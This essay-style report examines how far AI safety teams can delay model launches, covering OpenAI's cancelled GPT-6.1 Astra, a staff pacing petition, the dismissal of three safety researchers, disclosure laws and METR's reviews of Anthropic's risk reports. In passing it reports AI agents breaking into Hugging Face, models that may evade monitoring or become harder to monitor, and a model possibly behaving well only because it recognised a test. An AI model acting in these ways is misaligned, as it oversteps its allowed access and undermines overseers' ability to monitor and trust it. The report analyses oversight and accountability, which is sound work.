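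Several academics reached similar conclusions. Barez thought it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but said such decisions should not rest on a voluntary process alone. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, called for clear regulation led by governments, not AI companies. Baronchelli found it odd that people were even debating whether OpenAI should withhold the model, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison also supports Jackson's argument, because the law regulates brake safety instead of leaving it to carmakers.

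One of Jackson's readers replied that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model because OpenAI created it, but governments restrict the sale of many things that companies own. A better reply is that the company knows far more than any official. OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1, while American officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra and asked for no changes. The AI Security Institute didn't have time to finish testing whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring before it launched. Governments can also stop a model for poor reasons, as the American government may have done in June with Claude Fable 5.

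These are good reasons to keep safety teams inside companies, but they do not show that a company should have the only say. A government with the power to refuse a launch would not have prevented OpenAI from cancelling GPT-6.1, but that power would have mattered if OpenAI had read the same test results and decided to launch. To use it well, officials would need the results and enough time to check them, which would delay some launches of models that turned out to be safe. Barez also warned that companies might shape the outside checks to suit themselves.

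## A staff petition and the dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

Three days after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three of its safety staff. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. A petition that summer was named after the term, and 394 OpenAI employees signed it, according to a letter the three wrote after their dismissal.

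### A petition that executives signed too

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said that the world might need more time, but that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI research.

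*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the petition had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,200 a day later. The signatures came from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. OpenAI's 394 signatures would be about a third of the total.

Many of the signers were executives, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mark Chen, the executive who had moved OpenAI's safety teams into the research division, also signed. The petition was therefore hardly a staff revolt against management. The signers asked nothing of the companies, and nobody threatened to leave if the government refused.

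OpenAI's official reply was friendly, but neither it nor Sam Altman's comments required the company to delay its next launch. The company wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, the day after the petition appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

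### No launch that the petition is known to have changed

Within two weeks of the petition, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its work on Astra. Both OpenAI and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributed the delay to the Hugging Face break-in rather than the petition. The break-in also explains why OpenAI tightened its security, a subject the petition had not mentioned. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, less than six weeks after the petition.

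The petition is slightly more likely to have influenced Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November. Amodei had signed it, and he echoed its title in the essay where he discussed the company's voluntary actions. But he already favoured a slowdown, so he did not need a petition to persuade him. No public evidence shows that the petition changed a launch or a training run at either company.

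The petition may still have changed the arguments people could use inside a company. A researcher who wants more time for tests can now quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. An executive who wants to launch can quote the petition too, because its central claim is that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI's slowdown in August weakens the petition's claim a little, though slowing one model for some weeks is much easier than stopping.

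John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government became involved. The petition did not include this demand, which would have applied to the signers' own employers.

### The three researchers and their work

The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the Journal's account that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe what each of them did at the company.

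Tomek Korbak studied whether people can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. He tried to find out why this had become harder with models like Astra, as OpenAI had reported when it launched Astra. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. At OpenAI he worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on alignment evaluations, the general kind of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

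Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases.

All three therefore worked on the kind of evidence needed for launch decisions. None is known to have had a formal say in those decisions, and they do not claim in their letter that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a particular launch.

### What the three say happened

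OpenAI seems to have given each of the three researchers a different explanation. Korbak wrote on X that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI gave him no examples and put nothing in writing.

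Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He called the dismissals "pretextual".

Wang's case was about an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Messages to the executive then appeared among her own. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

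In the letter, Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for The Information's 1 September article about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They say that they do not know who the source was, and that they had no motive because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They deny telling the press about their dismissals, and say that OpenAI never raised with them a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo.

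They do not quite say that they followed every rule on contact with outsiders. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they stood at the time. They say Balesni kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and discussed the work with directors and senior executives, whom he understood to support it.

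### OpenAI's case

OpenAI maintains that it dismissed the three for mishandling information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said on 9 October a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

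OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo, which it said an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public. The memo's author "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

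There is a reasonable case for strictness about disclosures. OpenAI's safety staff handle details of its unreleased models, including ways to make them do dangerous things, and the company was about to give outside evaluators much more access. If employees decide for themselves what they may pass on, executives will probably share less with the safety team and the evaluators. A company can also dismiss someone for a real breach even if that person has raised valid concerns.

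OpenAI's silence about the details is harder to assess. Publishing them might harm the former employees or expose the information the company wanted to protect. But that does not explain why it would withhold them from the employees themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, which someone afraid of the answer would be unlikely to do.

### Where the accounts conflict

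OpenAI and the researchers agree that the company dismissed all three and that it objected to how they had handled information. They also agree that outside evaluators are important. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three broke them, and whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

METR's role in the dismissals is especially confusing. Korbak says his communication with METR was the only reason he heard for his dismissal. OpenAI told NPR that the misconduct went "beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. But when the company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. METR declined to comment to NPR.

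Much of this would be easy to check with the right documents. Wang's requests to IT should have left dated messages, and METR should have its own copies of what Korbak sent. The wording of OpenAI's policy in August would show whether it covered a technical contact for outside investigators. Without these records, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a breach or used the policy as a pretext to remove people it considered too close to its critics. Both could be true, since a company may enforce a vague rule more eagerly against employees it finds troublesome. The dispute resembles the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal after she opposed ChatGPT's adult mode.

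### Fear and the next launch review

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They were no longer at the company when they wrote this, and the published accounts quote no current employee who confirms it. Their explanation is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it.

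Such uncertainty could weaken a safety team when it most needs to object. A tester might get a strange result eight days before a launch and suspect that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Apollo has seen this before and could probably say within an afternoon whether the suspicion makes sense. But if the tester must first ask a lawyer whether they may call Apollo, and the lawyer takes a week, the launch review may go ahead without anyone questioning the result, even though no executive overruled the safety team.

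Official channels for reporting violations do not solve this problem, because the tester has only a technical question and may be wrong. OpenAI's directors also have an interest in these informal conversations, because an outside evaluator who knows which test to ask about can give them a view that does not come from management.

The petition is weak evidence that employees felt free to disagree. Signing it took little courage because the chief scientist and the chief research officer had signed too. It would take more courage to object to a model that both of them want to launch.

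### What followed by December

The three researchers made three recommendations, including that OpenAI keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it did not. METR and Apollo, which Balesni had helped to found, were among the four organisations whose on-site work OpenAI announced in November. Their presence does not show how freely OpenAI's staff may talk to them.

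The second recommendation was that OpenAI and other developers should not make models harder to monitor while they still depend on monitoring for safety. OpenAI said it agreed, but it had not specified the limit it promised at Astra's launch, so a researcher objecting to a particular model has little to cite beyond that agreement.

They also asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The October memo partly meets the first request. The second requires written rules, which would also help OpenAI, because it could point to the specific rule an employee had broken.

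OpenAI's public answers in October came from the company and the unnamed research leader, and none was given in the name of the three bodies that the researchers had addressed. The SSC has the best reason to look into the matter. It oversaw the company's Hugging Face investigation, on which two of the three researchers had worked, and one of its newest members, Paul Christiano, founded the organisation from which METR grew. That history should help him judge what an evaluator needs to know, though OpenAI might argue that he is not neutral about METR because of it.

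OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after the dismissals. No public evidence connects the dismissals with the launch or its timing. Only those who took part in the review could say whether the dismissals made anyone more hesitant.

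## How to check a claim that a safety team can or did delay a launch

Outsiders will probably never learn whether the dismissals at OpenAI made anyone hesitate during the review of GPT-6.2 Astra. They have a better chance of checking more definite claims, such as a company's statement that its safety team can stop a launch or has delayed one. These two claims need different evidence.

### A power and an event

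Mira Murati, as OpenAI's chief technology officer, sometimes delayed launches because safety teams asked her to, but the teams could not require a delay, and she refused to move the date of GPT-4o. Conversely, a committee may have full authority to halt releases but never use it because it never sees a model that it wants to halt.

To show that its safety team can stop a launch, a company would need a written rule that makes the launch wait for the team's approval. The rule should name the person who approves, and nobody involved in the launch should be able to override that person. It should also be hard to change quickly, so that an executive can't rewrite it and launch the next day. A penalty for bypassing the team would help, as would a technical lock, such as a release system that keeps a model unavailable until the safety team enters its approval. The joint safety board of OpenAI and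 Microsoft had no such lock, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

Evidence that the team *did* delay a launch has to show a sequence of events. Someone sets a launch date, and the team then objects that the model has not met a particular condition. Executives move the date after hearing the objection, and the launch goes ahead once the model meets the condition. Each step needs a date, preferably from a document written at the time. Everything else must also have been ready by the original date.

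No known case has the whole sequence in public. OpenAI named the planned release week for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and gave safety as the reason for missing it, but did not publish an objection or say who had made one. The public record for GPT-6.1 Astra includes a planned month, two failed tests and a cancellation, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether safety staff had to persuade anyone.

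A safety team's veto is easier to disprove than to prove. If the team formally refused to approve a model and the company launched it anyway, the team had no veto over that launch, even if the company had promised one in its framework.

### Which sources to trust

Sworn testimony and court files deserve the most weight, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers may have documents that contradict the lie. Internal documents that an outsider has read come next, followed by named sources, company statements and then anonymous reports. This ranking reflects how much a false statement would harm the source and how easily others could expose it.

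Whether a source witnessed the events matters more than its position in the ranking. Ilya Sutskever's sworn evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, for example, was secondhand. Testimony also covers only what the lawyers ask about. Zico Kolter, who had refused to discuss such matters with a reporter, testified to two requests for delay, but the published accounts do not identify the models.

A company statement that damages the company is usually more reliable than one that flatters it, and a statement made before a launch is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. OpenAI's announcement that it was slowing Astra, for example, came before the launch.

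Anonymous reports rank last because readers cannot judge the source's motives. But they are often the only evidence of an objection that failed, since a company has little reason to announce that it overruled its safety team. Several people who independently describe the same decision can outweigh a spokesperson's denial, but two articles that summarise the same book count as one source.

### Why an unused veto looks like no veto

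A veto can work without anyone using it. If engineers know that the safety team will refuse a model with a certain fault, they fix the fault first and the team approves the model. From outside, their company looks the same as one whose safety team approves every model because it cannot refuse.

An unbroken run of launches reveals little about whether a safety team has a real veto. Suppose, for illustration, that a real veto visibly blocks 5 percent of launches. With a nominal veto, which exists only on paper, 0.5 percent are still visibly blocked because executives occasionally drop a model for their own reasons. If launches are independent, the probability of seeing no block in 20 launches is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, with the real veto and 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90, with the nominal one.

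| Visible blocks in 20 launches | Probability with a real veto | Probability with a nominal veto | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.90 | Nominal, by about 2.5 to 1 |
| One | 0.38 | 0.09 | Real, by about 4 to 1 |
| Two | 0.19 | 0.004 | Real, by about 43 to 1 |

Someone who began by thinking a real veto and a nominal one equally likely should, after 20 launches without a block, put the chance that the veto is real at about 28 percent. A record of 20 launches is therefore only a weak reason for doubt. It would take about 50 launches without a block for the evidence to favour a nominal veto by ten to one, and by then the company might have changed its rules and most of its staff.

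The evidence is even weaker if people respect the veto. Suppose engineers fix so many problems in advance that a real veto blocks only 1 percent of launches. The probability of 20 launches without a block is then about 0.82, so that record favours a nominal veto by only about 1.2 to 1.

A single block is more informative, unless executives staged it, for example by cancelling a model they did not much want and crediting the safety team. If a company with a nominal veto has a one-in-four chance of doing this once in 20 launches, a single block favours a real veto by only about 1.3 to 1.

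One way to tell a staged block from a real one is to ask how much it cost the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used this argument in an October 2026 reply to the lawyer Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Amodei listed the delay of Claude Mythos among several actions that had been commercially costly and good for safety, and he acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. The argument is sound in principle, but outsiders rarely know the cost. If Anthropic was short of computing power in April, holding back Mythos Preview cost it much less than it appeared to.

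Knowing what happened when the safety team refused to approve a launch would be far more useful than counting blocks, but companies do not publish their refusals. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a refusal holds 95 percent of the time with a real veto and 30 percent of the time with a nominal one. One refusal that held would then favour a real veto by about 3 to 1, nearly as much as a block in 20 launches would. One refusal that executives overruled would favour a nominal veto by 14 to 1. Unless these figures are very wrong, a handful of recorded refusals can be stronger evidence than dozens of launches.

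### What companies must disclose by law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires certain developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), they must publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

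The reporting deadline gives safety staff a little leverage, because a large developer that launched a model without its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now face a penalty. But the report does not have to include objections, the name of the person who approved the launch or the originally planned launch date.

SB 53 also makes some company statements more trustworthy. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their own frameworks. If a large developer's framework required a safety officer's approval, and the company launched a model without that approval but claimed to have followed the framework, it could be fined up to $1 million. That is a small sum for these companies, but a finding that one had lied about safety could hurt it much more.

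The protection depends on what the company puts in the framework. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. An outsider who finds a strong promise in a safety policy should check whether the same promise appears in the document the company files to comply with the law.

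SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their directors about the reports it receives. That could help directors who would otherwise rely on the chief executive to tell them about problems.

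These rules would not cover many disputes about launches. If executives overrule a tester without breaking any rule, the tester may not be able to show a catastrophic danger, and an objection to an erotic chatbot would be unlikely to qualify. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to, so it might not have protected the three dismissed OpenAI researchers even if their contacts with METR were proper.

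New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, resembles the California law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed also banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor. The act has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law.

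The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the launch decision. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model covered, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable and how they decided to proceed. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities. Officials could use the reports to ask whether anyone had objected, but the public sees a summary at most.

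*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with the EU's rules and finds that they differ on key definitions and on which systems they cover. A company may therefore have to describe the same launch differently to different governments. Anyone who can obtain both descriptions can check them against each other.

### What METR could read and the public could not

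METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how much the public is missing. Anthropic published its second report in August 2026 and gave METR a fuller version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

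Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who had read the entire public report would therefore have been too optimistic about whether the safeguards were good enough for a launch.

A company can also be mistaken about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers. If a launch depends on a safeguard, the company can sincerely but wrongly report that the model met the condition.

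METR's October review was fairly light. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Even so, reviewers who know the company could suppress their review may word it more gently. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to have different terms.

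Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead read this information and share their evidence and conclusions.

The new arrangement let METR read much more, but it did not always let METR publish more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

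*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of a true public statement that left out something important. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

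The difference between private and public figures matters when a small change in a number can trigger stronger safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A safety researcher who wanted more precautions could have made a much stronger case with the private figures than with the public ones.

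In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, partly because of its own tests and other evidence that appeared later, but found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. Someone checking a claimed safety delay should look for the same kind of mistake, because the delay may be real even if the company's evidence does not establish it.

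METR's published conclusions cover how dangerous the models were, not whether anyone at Anthropic could have stopped a launch or had tried to. METR could investigate that with the access it now has, but someone would have to request the investigation.

Some critics doubt that METR could give a trustworthy answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally be disqualified from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

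METR has no authority over Anthropic, so it can't be treated as a regulator. This matters less for checking facts about a launch, because a reviewer doesn't need power over the company to read a dated message and confirm that a safety officer refused on 3 May. Friendship with Anthropic staff is a bigger problem, because it could influence which messages the reviewer asks to see.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could check its judgement. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the claim "our safety team can block any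 launch" is also too vague to check until the company specifies who can block it, under which rule and against whose wishes.

### What launch dates can reveal

GovAI's study *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* uses only public sources. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and identifies those that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States or not at all. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

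The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three fell into neither group. The researchers seem to have counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11 percent and 7 percent of 375 add up to about 68.

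This method doesn't require knowing the planned launch date, which is usually unknown. If a model is already available in the United States, its developer has evidently finished most of the engineering, so a later launch in Germany needs another explanation. But the method cannot detect a delay that a safety team imposes everywhere, because the American date moves too. For example, GPT-6 Astra could have launched weeks late in both the United States and Europe and still count as on time in Europe.

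The reasons for a delay are less certain than the dates. GovAI's reports do not go through formal peer review, and a company that dislikes data protection law has an incentive to blame it for a delay. The length of a delay can also depend on what counts as a launch. For example, Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers in both places could build applications with the model from the same day.

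Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that researchers found delays due to the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, but no strong evidence of delays due to the AI Act. The second result is unsurprising because the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable. The study cannot show what effect those rules will have now that they are enforceable.

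An outsider can look for models that a company uses itself, or sells to some customers, while withholding them from everyone else. OpenAI, for example, was already using Voice Engine in ChatGPT when it restricted outside developers' access, which makes an engineering explanation less likely. Such comparisons could help identify safety delays by ruling out some other explanations, though they won't show who objected.

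### A record that an auditor could check

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* mentions the organization's work on how independent reviewers could assess whether companies follow their safety frameworks. This would be much easier if companies kept a short record of every planned launch, including launches that never happened, with as few as six entries per launch.

| Entry | When staff write it | What an auditor could compare it with |
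|---|---|---|
| Planned date, and who set it | When someone sets or changes the date | Calendars, server bookings, marketing plans |
| Safety conditions for launch | Before the test results arrive | Safety framework, test plans |
| Each objection, and what the objector wants | The day someone objects | Messages, an interview with the objector |
| Answer to the objection, who gave it and why | The day of the decision | Minutes, an interview with the decision-maker |
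| Other work still unfinished | On the planned date | Engineering and legal records |
| Actual date, model version and changes made | Launch day, or the day of cancellation | System card, stored copy of the model |

For the imaginary launch that slipped from 1 June to 22 June, these entries would show whether the cause was a failed biology test or a shortage of servers, and whether the safety team had asked for an August launch and been overruled. Writing them would take perhaps an hour or two per launch, since most of the information is already in someone's inbox.

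An auditor would need some protection against entries that staff wrote or changed later. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of each entry on the day staff made it, as Anthropic did for undisclosed software flaws. A dishonest company might prepare several versions of an entry with different dates and reveal only the convenient one, so companies should number the hashes and let the auditor read every entry.

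Once a year, the company could publish how many launches the safety team reviewed, how many it refused to approve, how many of those refusals stood and how many executives overruled, and how many launches bypassed a required review. Outsiders could then replace the invented percentages for refusals with real ones. California's law already requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full text for five years, and five years would be a reasonable minimum for keeping launch records too.

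Companies would object that the entries are confidential, because a planned date is valuable to a competitor and an attacker might learn from an unresolved objection where a model is weak. This is a good reason to show the full record only to an auditor and to publish the totals some months later, but the totals would not identify any fault and should not be withheld. The company should commit in advance to publishing them, because Anthropic's redactions in November show how much a company can remove when it decides afterwards what is too sensitive.

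Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated in the report that it had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An auditor of launch records could make the same kind of statement. If the company refused to allow one, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

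Defensive record-keeping is harder to prevent. Courts have seen Sutskever's memo about Altman and messages from Meta's safety staff, and any company lawyer could cite them as reasons to write less down. A tester with a serious doubt might raise it by phone rather than in writing. Another might object to every launch to avoid blame if something went wrong. Product managers could enter a very late planned date to hide a delay, or a very early one to make an ordinary delay look like one made for safety.

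Some of this would be easy to catch. A planned date of 1 June is not credible if nobody had booked servers before July, and a tester who files the same objection ten times tells the auditor little. It would help to ask for the condition the model failed and the evidence for it, rather than general opinions about the launch. The auditor should also choose which staff to interview, speak to them without managers present, and ask what they decided not to write down.

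A determined company could still keep its real arguments out of the record. But it would then have to explain to the auditor why a launch was delayed by, say, three weeks when, according to the record, everything was ready and nobody had objected.
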